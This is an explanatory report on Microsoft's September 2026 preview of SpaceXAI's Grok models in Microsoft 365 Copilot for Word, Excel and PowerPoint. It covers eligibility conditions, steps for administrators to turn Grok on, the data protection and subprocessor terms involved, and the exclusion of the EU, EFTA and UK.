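# Grok in Microsoft 365 Copilot: access, model choice and tone in the preview begun in September 2026

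## What Microsoft added to Copilot, and how Copilot uses a model

On 12 September 2026 Microsoft began adding Grok to Microsoft 365 Copilot, its paid AI assistant for work in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and other Office apps. Grok is a family of AI models from SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk founded as xAI and which SpaceX has owned since February 2026. Most people who know Grok know it as the chatbot on the social network X, where users tag it under a post to ask whether the post is true. In Copilot it drafts and edits office documents for business customers. Copilot already used OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude model families. With Grok added, the model menu lists GPT, Claude, Grok and Auto, which leaves the choice to Copilot.

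Microsoft announced the release in a Tech Community post, "Expanding model choice in Copilot with Grok". It calls the release a preview, which is a limited release for testing whose features and terms may change before general release. According to Quintet's *Microsoft Adds Grok to Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint* (2026), Microsoft wants to see how customers use the models for everyday work, and will consider customer feedback, usage and fit with the product before deciding whether to add Grok to more of Copilot. The News International's *Microsoft adds grok models to Copilot across Word, Excel and PowerPoint* (2026) describes the same purpose. Both articles repeat Microsoft's assurance that it tests models and checks their safety before customers get them, but neither reports any results of those checks for Grok.

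The preview covers Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Shintaku (2026), a Microsoft employee who keeps a personal blog about the company's products, notes in *Microsoft 365 Copilot adds SpaceXAI Grok models for Word, Excel, PowerPoint* that it does not include Copilot Chat, the general chat window. Customers must belong to Microsoft's Frontier program, which gives enrolled customers Copilot features before general release. Microsoft describes these features as experimental and liable to change. An administrator must then switch Grok on for the tenant, which is one organisation's own Microsoft 365 environment. Quickenden (2026), in *Grok Models coming to M365 Copilot*, quotes Microsoft's statement that Grok will not be available in the European Union, the European Free Trade Association or the United Kingdom during the preview.

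None of these accounts gives the version of Grok in Copilot. Quintet, Shintaku and The News International refer only to "Grok models", and the menu in the picture that Quintet reproduces has a single entry, "Grok", with no number. SpaceXAI replaces its models quickly. buckleyPLANET's *Grok Bot versus Claude* (2026) dates Grok 4.6 to August and Grok 4.7 to October. Quintet reports that on the day before Microsoft's announcement, Musk postponed the launch of 4.7 because the model still stopped too early on hard tasks it could do. Someone who tried Grok in Word in September and again in November may therefore have used two different models under the same name.

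Microsoft also put SpaceXAI on its Online Services Subprocessor List. A subprocessor is an outside company that processes customer data on Microsoft's behalf, under Microsoft's contract with the customer. According to Microsoft's overview of AI subprocessors, such a company may use the data only to provide the service Microsoft hired it to provide, and it must pass a security and privacy assessment before it starts. By contrast, what Microsoft calls an AI independent processor handles data on its own terms, outside Microsoft's data protection agreement. Grok has reached Microsoft's customers under both arrangements, through different products, and much of the confusion about "Grok in Copilot" comes from mixing them up.

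### One request in Word, from start to finish

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or search a mailbox by itself, and it works only from its training and the material that the surrounding software sends it. Copilot is the software that gathers this material, sends it to a model, and turns the model's output into something that Word, Excel or PowerPoint can display or carry out.

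Suppose a purchasing manager has a nine-page supplier proposal open in Word. She opens the Copilot pane, picks Grok from the menu, and asks Copilot to cut the summary to half a page and correct the delivery dates using the email the supplier sent last week. The model receives much more than the sentence or two she typed.

Part of the rest is a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the operator of an AI product gives the model before the user's request. The user normally does not see it. A system prompt typically describes the product, sets the format of the model's answers and lists things to decline. SpaceXAI operates the chatbot on X, while Microsoft operates Copilot. Windows Central's *Grok is officially inside Microsoft Word and Excel* predicts that Microsoft's instructions will keep Grok's replies professional. Microsoft has not published the wording of those instructions.

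Copilot also includes the open document in the model's input. To shorten a summary, the model needs the text of the proposal. To edit the page rather than write a new paragraph in the side pane, it also needs some description of the document's structure, such as which lines are headings and where the summary begins and ends.

The supplier's email is harder because it is not in the document. To find it, Copilot uses what Microsoft calls Work IQ, which searches an organisation's emails, meetings, chats and files for material relevant to the task. Copilot uses only what the user already has permission to open, so it cannot use a message in a colleague's private mailbox. Spataro (2026) argues in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* that giving a model access to all this is not enough, because the hard part is picking out what matters. He says Microsoft 365 holds more than 19.5 exabytes of data (an exabyte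 is a billion gigabytes), with 90 billion emails and 15 billion Teams messages added every week.

Those are figures for all of Microsoft's customers together, but even one firm's mail is far too much for a model to read at once. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in for a single request. According to buckleyPLANET, the window of Grok 4.7 is 500,000 tokens, or short pieces of text that are often parts of words. That is enough for several hundred pages, though Copilot need not use all of it. Work IQ therefore has to select what the model reads, and this selection affects the answer as much as the model does. If Work IQ retrieves an earlier email with the old delivery dates, Grok will put those dates in the summary, and so would GPT or Claude. Spataro, who runs marketing for Microsoft's workplace AI, says that Work IQ gives more accurate answers than conventional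 programming interfaces can. That is Microsoft's opinion of its own product, and an organisation can check it only on its own files.

Copilot then sends the whole bundle to a model. The user's choice in the menu determines which company provides that model. Microsoft serves some OpenAI models itself, and IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default* (2026) reports that Microsoft also calls OpenAI's own service. Claude and Grok come from companies that Microsoft engages as subprocessors. A single task can also use more than one model. In Researcher, a Copilot tool that compiles reports, one model can write the report and another can then review it to improve its completeness and structure, according to Microsoft's overview of subprocessors.

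The model returns text, which Copilot can use in two ways. It can show the text in the side pane as an answer, which is nearly all that early versions did. It can also treat the text as commands for the application, such as replacing a paragraph, changing dates or applying a heading style. Microsoft made the second way the default in Word, Excel and PowerPoint in April 2026. In announcing that release, Microsoft admitted that Copilot had been a "passive partner" until then. It could answer questions about a document but often failed when asked to change one, because the models of the time were not good enough at operating the applications. Newer models follow instructions more reliably over a series of edits. In Excel, the commands can build formulas, tables and charts in the workbook, and in PowerPoint they can update an existing deck within the company's template.

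The purchasing manager then reviews the changes and keeps the ones she wants. Microsoft describes this control as "non-negotiable". The same announcement lists easier previews of changes, and clearer explanations of what changed and why, as still to come, so in April users still had to do much of the checking themselves. This is little work for a half-page summary but a lot for a workbook in which Copilot has rewritten forty formulas.

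Microsoft reports that people used Copilot more and rated it higher with the new editing features. Over about a month, the number of times each user tried Copilot per week rose by 52% in Word, 67% in Excel and 11% in PowerPoint, and the rate of thumbs-up ratings rose by 21%, 65% and 25%, respectively. Microsoft doesn't give the starting levels, so a large rise may have begun from a low base. The ratings also measure whether users were pleased, which doesn't establish whether a formula was right. The figures date from months before Grok was added to Copilot, so they aren't evidence that Grok uses the editing features well.

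Choosing Grok instead of GPT therefore replaces only the model. Word, Work IQ, the permissions and the review of changes all remain Microsoft's. Grok in Word may not have the live access to posts on X that it has on X itself, because that connection comes from the product, not the model. Neither Quintet nor Shintaku mentions such a connection in Copilot. This matters to organisations that want Grok for its live access, which buckleyPLANET recommends to marketing and communications staff and considers the one feature that no competitor can copy.

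### Other products that put Grok next to Microsoft's name

Four other offerings could be described as "Grok in Microsoft", and three of them predate the Copilot preview by more than six months.

Microsoft Foundry, formerly Azure AI Foundry, is a cloud service from which developers rent models to build software. Axios' *Microsoft will host Elon Musk's Grok in its cloud* (2025) reported Grok's arrival there on 19 May 2025, when Microsoft's catalogue held about 1,900 models. Stocktwits' *Microsoft Taps Elon Musk-Led xAI’s Grok To Diversify AI Stack* reported that the first Grok models there were Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini. Foundry customers pay by the amount of text they process. For a later model, Grok 4.1 Fast, buckleyPLANET cites a listed price of $0.20 per million tokens sent to the model and $0.50 per million tokens it produces. Office workers don't use Foundry directly, though they may use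 programs built with it.

Copilot Studio is the most likely source of mistakes, because of its name. Organisations use it to build their own AI agents, such as one that answers staff questions about holiday leave. Microsoft's *More choice, more flexibility* announced Grok 4.1 Fast for Copilot Studio. According to a notice to administrators reposted by Pupuweb (2026), the text-only model would be available to customers in the United States from 19 February 2026, and would be off until an administrator opted in for the whole tenant. Under this arrangement, SpaceXAI was an outside provider, not a Microsoft subprocessor. Shintaku warns readers about a help page from that period, "Connect to SpaceXAI models", which still turns up in searches, and sums up its message as "use at your own risk". An administrator who relies on that page to judge the Word preview will misunderstand who is responsible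 for the data.

GitHub Copilot is a separate product from Microsoft 365 Copilot. It is a programming assistant from GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and its menu of models for writing code has included Grok since August 2025.

SpaceXAI's own add-ins are the most similar product, since they also put Grok inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Тітаренко's *ШІ на службі офісних рутин*, a Ukrainian article on their release, describes them doing much the same work: writing text, analysing data and making slides. Users install them separately and need a Grok subscription, and the add-ins don't involve Copilot. Someone using Grok in Word may therefore be sending documents to SpaceXAI under either Microsoft's contract or SpaceXAI's, depending on the product.

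| Product | Who uses it | Who supplies it to the customer | Available from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Office workers in Frontier organisations | Microsoft, with SpaceXAI as subprocessor | September 2026 (preview) |
| Grok in Microsoft Foundry | Software developers | Microsoft | May 2025 |
| Grok in GitHub Copilot | Programmers | GitHub, a Microsoft company | August 2025 |
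| Grok 4.1 Fast in Copilot Studio | People who build agents for their organisation | SpaceXAI, as an outside provider | February 2026 (United States) |
| Grok add-ins for Office | Grok subscribers | SpaceXAI | June and July 2026 |

### Why Copilot has several suppliers

Copilot originally ran on OpenAI's models. Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019, according to a Financial Times figure repeated by Stocktwits. On 24 September 2025, Microsoft (2025) added Anthropic's Claude, first in Researcher and Copilot Studio, while stressing that OpenAI's latest models would continue to power Copilot. The official reason was choice, and ITPro's *Satya Nadella says 'our multi-model approach goes beyond choice'* reports that the company aimed to give customers more flexibility.

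Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analyst firm that follows the company, collected two other explanations from press reports of the time: Microsoft's own tests had found that Claude gave better results than GPT, or Microsoft wanted to depend less on OpenAI. Both could be true alongside the official reason. Windows Central's article on Grok adds that another supplier gives Copilot a fallback when one has an outage. This is the journalist's explanation, and the only sentence the article quotes from Microsoft's post is about access to leading models.

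The best evidence for Microsoft's stated reason is how often it has changed its preferred model. According to IDM, Claude became the default in Excel and PowerPoint in May 2026, and in July Microsoft named OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 as the preferred model in those apps and in Word, Copilot Chat and Cowork (Copilot's workspace for long tasks). "Every 60 days at least, there's a new king of the hill," Spataro had told Fortune in March, and he said customers wanted a platform that spared them from switching vendors each time. Microsoft has an interest in saying so, since a customer who can change models inside Copilot has less reason to leave it, but the changes in default fit his description rather well.

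Claude's history also suggests how a new supplier's role in Copilot can grow. Claude started as an option in a couple of tools. In January 2026 Anthropic became a subprocessor, and Microsoft turned Claude on by default for commercial tenants outside the EU, EFTA and the UK. Microsoft is due to do the same on 9 December 2026 for tenants inside those regions that have made no choice themselves, according to ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates* (2026). SpaceXAI was a subprocessor from the first day of the Grok preview, but Grok remains off by default and Microsoft has promised nothing further. Windows Central wrote in September that it expected general support to follow. Quintet and The News International were more cautious, reporting that Microsoft was still deciding whether to extend Grok at all. When Spataro described Copilot's choice of models on 17 November, he named OpenAI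 and Anthropic as the suppliers whose models employees can select by hand, and did not mention SpaceXAI.

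## Who can use Grok, and how an administrator turns it on

A worker sees Grok in the model menu only if five conditions hold. Some depend on the organisation and others on the user, so two colleagues at the same firm can have different menus.

| Condition | Who states it |
|---|---|
| The user has a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence | A Microsoft employee, on his personal blog (Shintaku) |
| The user or the organisation belongs to Frontier | Microsoft, as Quintet reports; Shintaku adds that a user can enrol without the organisation |
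| The tenant is outside the EU, EFTA and the UK | Microsoft, in a sentence that Quickenden quotes |
| An administrator has turned SpaceXAI on | Microsoft, as Quintet and The News International report |
| The user is working in Word, Excel or PowerPoint | Microsoft, as Quintet reports |

Only the licence condition has Shintaku as its sole source. His post of 14 September summarises his employer's announcement but is not an official company statement. The condition is still plausible, because Microsoft sells the use of Copilot inside the Office apps as part of the paid product.

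### Regions, government tenants and individual subscribers

The regional exclusion covers the 27 EU countries, the four EFTA members (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland) and the UK. It doesn't cover Canada, Australia or Japan, so Frontier customers there are nominally eligible. Quickenden expected the release to start in the United States and reach customers in phases, so eligible customers elsewhere may have had to wait.

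Microsoft hasn't confirmed how Grok's regional exclusion applies to companies that operate in several regions. The most likely reading is that it depends on the tenant's region, so a London employee of an American company would get Grok and a New York employee of a British company would not. Microsoft excludes "Frontier customers in" the named places, and the customer is normally the organisation, not the employee. Microsoft's instructions for Claude also set the default by the organisation's region. Quickenden seems to suggest that organisations with "tenants in multi region" could use Grok in a tenant outside Europe, but the sentence breaks off before explaining how. Until Microsoft clarifies the rule, a cautious administrator of a tenant with staff in several regions could give Grok only to those outside the excluded countries.

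Government tenants are probably excluded too, although the reported conditions don't mention them. Microsoft keeps Claude out of its US government clouds because Claude isn't yet certified there under FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services, and administrators of those tenants don't see a switch for it. Grok came to Copilot later than Claude and by the same route. Microsoft has relied on models it hosts itself to bring newer Copilot features to government customers. According to its *Copilot Cowork now offers model choice and browser use (Frontier)*, hosting GPT-5.5 on Azure, Microsoft's own cloud, made Cowork available to them.

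People who pay for their own Microsoft 365 subscription almost certainly can't use Grok in this preview, although they have been able to join Frontier since September 2025. They lack the business licence on Shintaku's list, and they have no administrator to turn on the setting, which is off by default. Quintet also describes the release as one for "some business users". Microsoft hasn't explicitly ruled individuals out, however, and Shintaku's remark that "the user" can enrol could be read to include them.

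### Joining Frontier

An organisation joins Frontier through the Microsoft 365 admin centre, the website where administrators manage licences, users and settings. In late 2025 the option was listed under the Copilot settings as "Copilot Frontier", and an administrator could give access to nobody, everybody or chosen users. The option's current name and location are unconfirmed. Joining Frontier doesn't turn Grok on. Quintet describes the SpaceXAI setting as separate.

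Frontier membership also covers much more than Grok. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 features in Microsoft's announcements at its November conference, of which only 76 were generally available. The headline Copilot features needed Frontier, an extra licence or both. One of them is Autopilot, an agent that runs all the time and has its own account, mailbox and files, which Microsoft (2026) scheduled to reach Frontier customers in November. A firm that joins only to compare Grok with GPT on a few spreadsheets therefore becomes eligible for an agent that can work without someone directing each step. This is a good reason to enrol a small test group first, if the setting still allows it.

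### The administrator's steps

Microsoft's published instructions for this part of the admin centre cover Claude. Topedia, a blog on Microsoft 365 administration, describes the same route for OpenAI, and Shintaku writes that SpaceXAI has the same type of switch as Claude. The steps below apply those instructions to SpaceXAI, with a note on each step that goes beyond what Microsoft or Shintaku has confirmed.

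1. Sign in to the Microsoft 365 admin centre with the AI Administrator role.
2. Open Copilot, then Settings, then View all, and select "AI providers operating as Microsoft subprocessors".
3. Find the entry for SpaceXAI. (Its exact label is unconfirmed. Microsoft's older material uses the name xAI.)
4. Choose who may use it: all users, or particular users or groups. (Microsoft offers this choice for Claude. For Grok in the Office apps it is very likely but unconfirmed.)
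5. Save the change, then look at the model menu from the account of someone who should have Grok.

Microsoft's pages give different roles for the first step. The page about Claude in Word, Excel and PowerPoint specifies an AI Administrator, while the general instructions for Claude require a Global Administrator, who has power over the whole tenant. A notice from Microsoft (2025) suggests that the lesser role is enough, because AI Administrators have been able to change every setting in the Copilot section since January 2025. It makes sense to try that role first and to involve a Global Administrator only if the change is blocked.

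The route in the second step also varies. The general instructions for Claude use a "Data access" page to turn the provider on and a "User access" page to turn it off. The "View all" route is safer, since it appears both on Microsoft's page about Claude in the Office apps and in Topedia's *OpenAI as a subprocessor for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio* (July 2026).

The words "operating as Microsoft subprocessors" in the page's title matter because the older opt-in for Grok in Copilot Studio was on different terms. Claude's history suggests that if an organisation accepted Grok there in February, its consent won't carry over to Word. When Anthropic became a subprocessor, Microsoft retired the earlier opt-in for Claude, and customers in Europe who had used it had to opt in again.

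According to Microsoft's notice to administrators, they can assign an outside model provider to specific people or to groups in Entra ID, Microsoft's directory of an organisation's accounts. Microsoft introduced this option in late April 2026, five months before Grok reached Word. Topedia's *Granular access control for third-party AI model providers in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) mentions xAI as a provider available only in the United States. Given the timing, this refers to the Copilot Studio arrangement.

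The control applies to a provider, not to individual models. An administrator can give the finance team access to SpaceXAI but can't choose which versions of Grok the team can use. When Microsoft adopts a new version, everyone in the group gets it. The assignment also applies in Copilot Studio and the Power Platform, Microsoft's tools for building business apps and agents. For Claude, Microsoft provides a further control in the Power Platform admin centre. An administrator who wants Grok in Word but not in home-made agents could check there for a SpaceXAI equivalent.

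In Quintet's September picture, the menu to check in the last step is headed "General use". The panel around it may look different now because Microsoft redesigned Copilot in all three apps in October. Users can mistake SpaceXAI's own Word add-in for Grok in Copilot because the add-in opens a sidebar in the document. If an employee reports having Grok, the administrator should ask whether it appears in Copilot's menu or in a separate sidebar, since only the menu entry shows that the setting worked.

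Microsoft releases Copilot features to some of a tenant's users before the rest, so Grok may work for one account before everyone in the group has access, or be missing from an account even though the setting is correct. Testing two or three accounts is more reliable than testing one.

### Keeping Grok off

An organisation that doesn't want Grok doesn't need to do anything today, because the setting is off by default. It may not stay off, however. Microsoft announced in *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* that the setting for models run by OpenAI would be off from 9 July 2026. Topedia reported that this setting would change to on for all users on 24 July unless an administrator acted first, which gave administrators 15 days.

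Microsoft hasn't announced anything similar for SpaceXAI. But the OpenAI case shows that Microsoft may change a setting left at its default, while it respects a choice that an administrator has made. Topedia advised organisations that didn't want the OpenAI-run models to select "No users". Making the same choice for SpaceXAI, if the page offers it, is safer than relying on the default. Microsoft lets customers subscribe to notifications of changes to its list of subprocessors, and it advises administrators to check each AI provider's status themselves.

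### Four cases

To use Grok, a person needs a Copilot licence, enrolment in Frontier and access to SpaceXAI from an administrator. These are three separate lists, and a user has to be on all of them. For example, an engineering firm might enrol 60 people in Frontier and give SpaceXAI to a group of 25 estimators, five of whom are not among the 60. If all 25 have Copilot licences, 20 should see Grok in Excel once the release reaches them, and the other five won't until the firm adds them to Frontier. The simplest way to avoid this is to use the same group for Frontier and SpaceXAI.

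If the firm had never joined Frontier, its 400 licences would still cover Copilot in the Office apps, with GPT and, unless the administrator had turned it off, Claude. Grok would not be available. "If you don't know what this is, you're not going to see these models," Shintaku writes of Frontier. It is unconfirmed whether the SpaceXAI setting appears in such a tenant, but turning it on wouldn't remove the need to join Frontier. The firm could join, which would expose it to more experimental features, or wait for a general release, which Microsoft hasn't promised.

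A London architecture practice with its own British tenant can't get Grok in Copilot during the preview, even if it has licences and belongs to Frontier. Frontier does have European members, and its version of Cowork with GPT-5.5, for example, is open to customers in the EU. A British administrator can turn on Claude, which is off by default, but can't turn on Grok because Microsoft hasn't made it available to British tenants. The change due on 9 December for European tenants applies only to Claude. If the London office belongs to an American parent's tenant, it's unclear whether its staff can use Grok, and the parent's administrator should ask Microsoft before giving them access.

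The last case is a claims handler in Ohio whose employer has set up Grok correctly but who has no Copilot licence. She has Word and Excel through an ordinary Microsoft 365 subscription, which isn't the same as a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence. Unlicensed workers used to have a basic Copilot chat pane inside the Office apps, but Microsoft began removing it in April 2026, so she may find no Copilot in Word and therefore no menu in which to look for Grok. She may still be able to use Copilot Chat in a browser, but Grok isn't offered there. She needs a licence to use Grok, even if her manager adds her to the SpaceXAI group.

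### When Grok is missing from the menu

The steps below start with what a user can check in seconds. Settings that only an administrator can see come near the end, and waiting comes last.

1. The app. Copilot Chat, Outlook and Teams don't offer Grok.
2. The licence. If Word shows no Copilot pane at all, the user probably has no Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, or is signed in to Word with a personal account instead of the work one.
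3. The region. If the tenant belongs to an organisation in the EU, EFTA or the UK, the search ends here for as long as the preview lasts.
4. Frontier. The administrator should check that enrolment covers this particular user, and not just that the organisation has joined.
5. The SpaceXAI setting. It may still be off, or on for a group that leaves this user out. An administrator who remembers turning Grok on may have used the older opt-in for Copilot Studio.
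6. The rollout. If everything else is in order, the release may not have reached this user yet. It helps to compare with a colleague who has the same licence and belongs to the same groups, and to try Word in a browser as well as on the desktop, because Microsoft lists its Copilot releases separately for Windows, the web, Mac and phones.

If the menu shows GPT but neither Claude nor Grok, the cause is probably the fifth item, since both outside providers depend on settings on the same page. If Claude appears but Grok doesn't, the cause could be any item from the third to the sixth.

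Grok may also disappear after it has worked for a while. The first causes to check are a change to the user's groups and a decision by the administrator to turn SpaceXAI off. Microsoft can also change or withdraw the feature, since this is a preview. Before relying on Grok for a monthly report, staff should know how they would produce it with another model.

### Where the preview stands in December 2026

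As of early December, no published account reports a change to the preview's apps, regions or conditions since September. The most recent account, from buckleyPLANET on 13 November, still described a release that had started with Frontier customers and called Grok "an admin decision". An unreported change in the three weeks since then is possible.

Microsoft has given no date for the end of the preview, a general release or Grok's arrival in Europe. It has had two obvious occasions to announce a wider release. The headings in its 30 October round-up of new Copilot features don't name Grok, although they include a "model update" for PowerPoint. At the November conference, Spataro's main announcements were Autopilot, Workspaces, Code and a new home screen for Copilot. Grok's absence from both lists is weak evidence about Microsoft's plans, because neither occasion was about Grok and the preview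 was only about two months old.

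## What happens to an organisation's data

An organisation that turns on Grok in Copilot has an agreement with Microsoft and signs nothing with SpaceXAI. Two documents in that agreement govern the data: the Product Terms, which contain the conditions for each Microsoft product, and the Data Protection Addendum, which limits what Microsoft may do with a customer's data. Shintaku writes that both apply to Grok in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, along with Enterprise Data Protection, Microsoft's name for its privacy and security promises to business users of Copilot. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) is consistent with this. It covers revisions to the Product Terms up to 15 November, and no entry creates an exception for Grok or mentions SpaceXAI.

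### Who answers to the customer

In the April 2025 edition of the addendum, Microsoft (2025) accepts responsibility for its subprocessors' compliance with Microsoft's obligations, so if SpaceXAI mishandled a customer's spreadsheet, the customer would take the matter up with Microsoft. Microsoft's written contract with each subprocessor must require at least the level of protection that the addendum requires of Microsoft. If Microsoft learns of a breach, it must notify the customer "promptly and without undue delay". A customer whose legal duties require more than Microsoft's standard audit reports can ask for an audit that includes a subprocessor's systems, at the customer's expense.

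The same edition's section on previews could remove much of this protection. Previews "may employ lesser or different privacy and security measures" than finished products. Unless Microsoft notes otherwise, customers should not put personal data, or any data covered by legal or regulatory requirements, into a preview, and the addendum's data security section does not apply. Where Microsoft allows personal data in a preview, most of the addendum applies, but Microsoft may process the data in any country where it or its subprocessors operate.

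Microsoft calls the Grok release a preview. Shintaku's statement that Grok comes with the same commitments as the rest of Copilot suggests that Microsoft allows personal data in it, but his post is a summary that doesn't mention the preview clause. A customer should ask Microsoft to confirm in writing whether personal data is allowed, because any workbook with employees' or clients' names contains it. The customer's lawyer should also read the current edition of the addendum, which Microsoft dates to November 2026.

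Microsoft used to give six months' notice before a new subprocessor could receive customer data. PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026) quotes a clause added on 22 May 2026 that shortens this to 30 days for AI subprocessors and lets customers disable one "until at least 6 months after notice". If Microsoft gave notice of SpaceXAI on 12 September, customers can disable it until at least mid-March 2027. PPC Land concludes that the right to block a supplier then expires, but the words "at least" allow Microsoft to keep the option longer. It has done so for Claude, which administrators can still turn off a year after Microsoft announced Anthropic's new role.

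### Training, retention and human review

Microsoft promises Copilot's business customers that it doesn't use their prompts, Copilot's replies or the files Copilot reads to train foundation models, the large general models behind products like Copilot. It made that promise before Grok was added to Copilot. Microsoft doesn't mention training in its rule that a subprocessor may use data only for the service it provides. But the rule appears to forbid SpaceXAI from training the next version of Grok on a customer's data, because that would serve SpaceXAI's own purposes.

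Microsoft's terms for a different product support this reading. Under an explicit clause in Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms*, customers of Dragon Copilot, an assistant for clinicians, instruct Microsoft to use their data to train AI models and to have people review it for that purpose. The clause is among the exceptions to the addendum, and the July 2026 edition of those exceptions has no entry for Microsoft 365 Copilot.

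Microsoft says in its overview of AI subprocessors that it may also use these companies for troubleshooting and to "support building product features". It doesn't say which suppliers do this work or whether they see customer content in doing so.

The rules on retention are less clear than those on training. Under the April 2025 addendum, customers can delete the data they store in Microsoft's services at any time. After a subscription ends, Microsoft keeps the data for 90 days so the customer can extract it, then deletes it within another 90 days. Those periods apply to stored files and messages, but Microsoft hasn't published how long SpaceXAI keeps a copy of a prompt after Grok has answered it.

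itelio's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 available in Copilot Cowork (Frontier)*, a repost of a Microsoft notice, describes a Claude model that requires Anthropic to retain data under separate terms. Microsoft left that model off by default and told administrators about the condition. The known accounts of the Grok release mention no similar condition, which is mild evidence that there isn't one. Still, the Claude example means that an administrator can't assume every model from an approved supplier has the same retention terms.

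Under the April 2025 addendum, Microsoft's staff have no standing access to customer data in its core online services, and any access they need must be approved and temporary. Whether SpaceXAI's staff can read prompts is unconfirmed. AI companies commonly keep requests that their automatic filters flag as abusive so that a person can check them. Microsoft opted Copilot out of this review for the OpenAI models it hosts on Azure, but that decision predates Grok and concerns a service Microsoft runs itself. SpaceXAI must match Microsoft's level of protection, which should restrict who sees the data but doesn't rule out human review.

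### Where Grok runs

Microsoft has not publicly confirmed whether Grok runs on Microsoft's servers or SpaceXAI's when someone uses it in Word, Excel or PowerPoint, though SpaceXAI's are more likely.

The main reason is that Microsoft separates models it hosts and operates itself from models supplied by AI subprocessors, and it promises that "Data does not leave Microsoft" only for the models it hosts. The other two outside suppliers in the model menu, Anthropic and OpenAI, also run models on their own infrastructure. Microsoft describes Claude in Copilot Studio as hosted outside Microsoft, even though Anthropic is a subprocessor. OpenAI's infrastructure can handle Copilot requests now that OpenAI is a subprocessor, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

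However, Microsoft may run Grok for Copilot itself, since it has hosted Grok models in Foundry since May 2025. A company's status as a subprocessor also doesn't establish where the model runs, because Microsoft's examples of AI subprocessors include Fireworks AI, whose software runs open models on Microsoft Foundry.

Customers may find more information in Microsoft's list of subprocessors. The tables of technology suppliers in the February 2025 edition (Microsoft, 2025) have a column for processing locations, with entries such as "United States" or "Worldwide". If the current edition keeps that column, SpaceXAI's row should at least name the countries where it processes data.

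The addendum covers data in environments that either Microsoft or its subprocessors control, so the same party is responsible whether or not SpaceXAI runs the model. If SpaceXAI does run it, however, SpaceXAI can physically get at the data. A break-in there could expose customers' prompts, and a court could order SpaceXAI to hand over whatever it had kept.

### Grok under SpaceXAI's own terms

The terms were almost the opposite when Grok 4.1 Fast reached Copilot Studio in February 2026. Microsoft's *xAI Grok 4.1 Fast now available in Copilot Studio for US customers* (2026) warned administrators that SpaceXAI hosted the model outside Microsoft's environments, beyond its "compliance and audit boundaries". Microsoft's Product Terms and addendum did not apply, so a customer with a complaint about its data would have had to pursue it under SpaceXAI's terms of service and data processing addendum.

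Those terms still applied in June, when Microsoft listed SpaceXAI's models in Copilot Studio as external. Microsoft also warned that its compliance with the payment card industry's security standard didn't cover these models, so an agent running on Grok wasn't suitable for handling card numbers.

Microsoft has not confirmed whether SpaceXAI's new status in September also changed the terms in Copilot Studio. It may well have, since Anthropic's change to subprocessor status covered Copilot Studio as well as the Office apps. But Shintaku's post applies the new commitments to Grok "when used in this scenario", meaning Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Until Microsoft confirms otherwise, it is safer for an organisation with Grok agents in Copilot Studio to assume that SpaceXAI's terms still govern them.

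Consumer terms offer a business the least protection. In 2025, the terms for Grok's own app and website let xAI train its models on conversations unless users opted out. An employee who pastes a budget into a personal Grok account is covered by the consumer terms, whatever the employer has agreed with Microsoft.

| Where someone uses Grok | Terms that govern the data | Who runs the model |
|---|---|---|
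| Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint | Microsoft's Product Terms and Data Protection Addendum, subject to the preview clause | Probably SpaceXAI (unconfirmed) |
| Copilot Studio | SpaceXAI's business terms at launch; any change since September is unconfirmed | SpaceXAI at launch |
| Grok's own app or website | SpaceXAI's consumer terms | SpaceXAI |

### How Claude's terms changed

Claude was first offered in Copilot on terms much like those for Grok in Copilot Studio. In September 2025, administrators had to opt in and accept Anthropic's contract, and Microsoft told them that Anthropic hosted the models outside Microsoft. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025) called the release rushed and raised a concern that audit records lacked detail when Researcher used Claude.

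Microsoft soon began replacing the old arrangement, adding a new setting to the admin centre on 8 December 2025. On 7 January 2026, 105 days after Claude's arrival, Anthropic became a subprocessor and Microsoft turned Claude on by default outside Europe. Microsoft removed the last of the old arrangement on 1 May.

The Office apps had a separate setting with less consistent defaults. itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* says Claude would be on by default in Excel and PowerPoint from 4 May and in Word from the summer. For editing in Word, however, Microsoft kept Claude off in the EU, EFTA and the UK unless an administrator enabled it. The default in Europe is due to change on 9 December 2026, eleven months after it changed elsewhere.

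Grok has followed the first part of this path. It entered Copilot Studio under its maker's terms in February and came under Microsoft's contract, in the Office apps, about seven months later. If it continues to follow Claude, Microsoft will next turn it on by default. That step took even less time with the models that OpenAI runs. ChangePilot's *OpenAI as a Copilot subprocessor* reports that OpenAI joined the subprocessor list on 23 June 2026. Microsoft turned those models on by default on 24 July, 31 days later, just after a 30-day notice period would have ended. SpaceXAI has been on the list for about twelve weeks and Grok is still off by default, so the notice period can't be the reason for the delay.

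These two cases are a poor guide to whether Microsoft will do the same for Grok, which is an optional extra. OpenAI's models were already the basis of Copilot, and some features had come to depend on Claude and stopped working without it.

### The EU Data Boundary and the exclusion of Europe

Under the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft commits to storing and processing its EU and EFTA customers' data within that region for listed services, with some exceptions. Without it, Microsoft may transfer European data to the United States or elsewhere under standard contract clauses approved by the European Commission. The commitment is therefore stricter than European law generally requires.

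Microsoft has given no public reason for leaving Europe out of the Grok preview. The EU Data Boundary is a plausible reason. If Grok runs only on SpaceXAI's servers in the United States, every request from a German customer would leave the region, and Microsoft would have to make an exception to a promise it advertises. The Copilot Studio notice in February listed the boundary among the commitments that did not apply to Grok.

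The boundary only partly explains why Grok is excluded in Europe. Claude is also outside the boundary, but Microsoft offered it there with the setting off and could have done the same with Grok. The April 2025 addendum also makes an exception for previews, letting Microsoft process their data abroad. The UK isn't in the boundary, so the boundary doesn't explain the British exclusion. Microsoft's separate promise to process Copilot requests within certain countries doesn't explain it either, because a footnote limits that promise to models hosted on Azure OpenAI.

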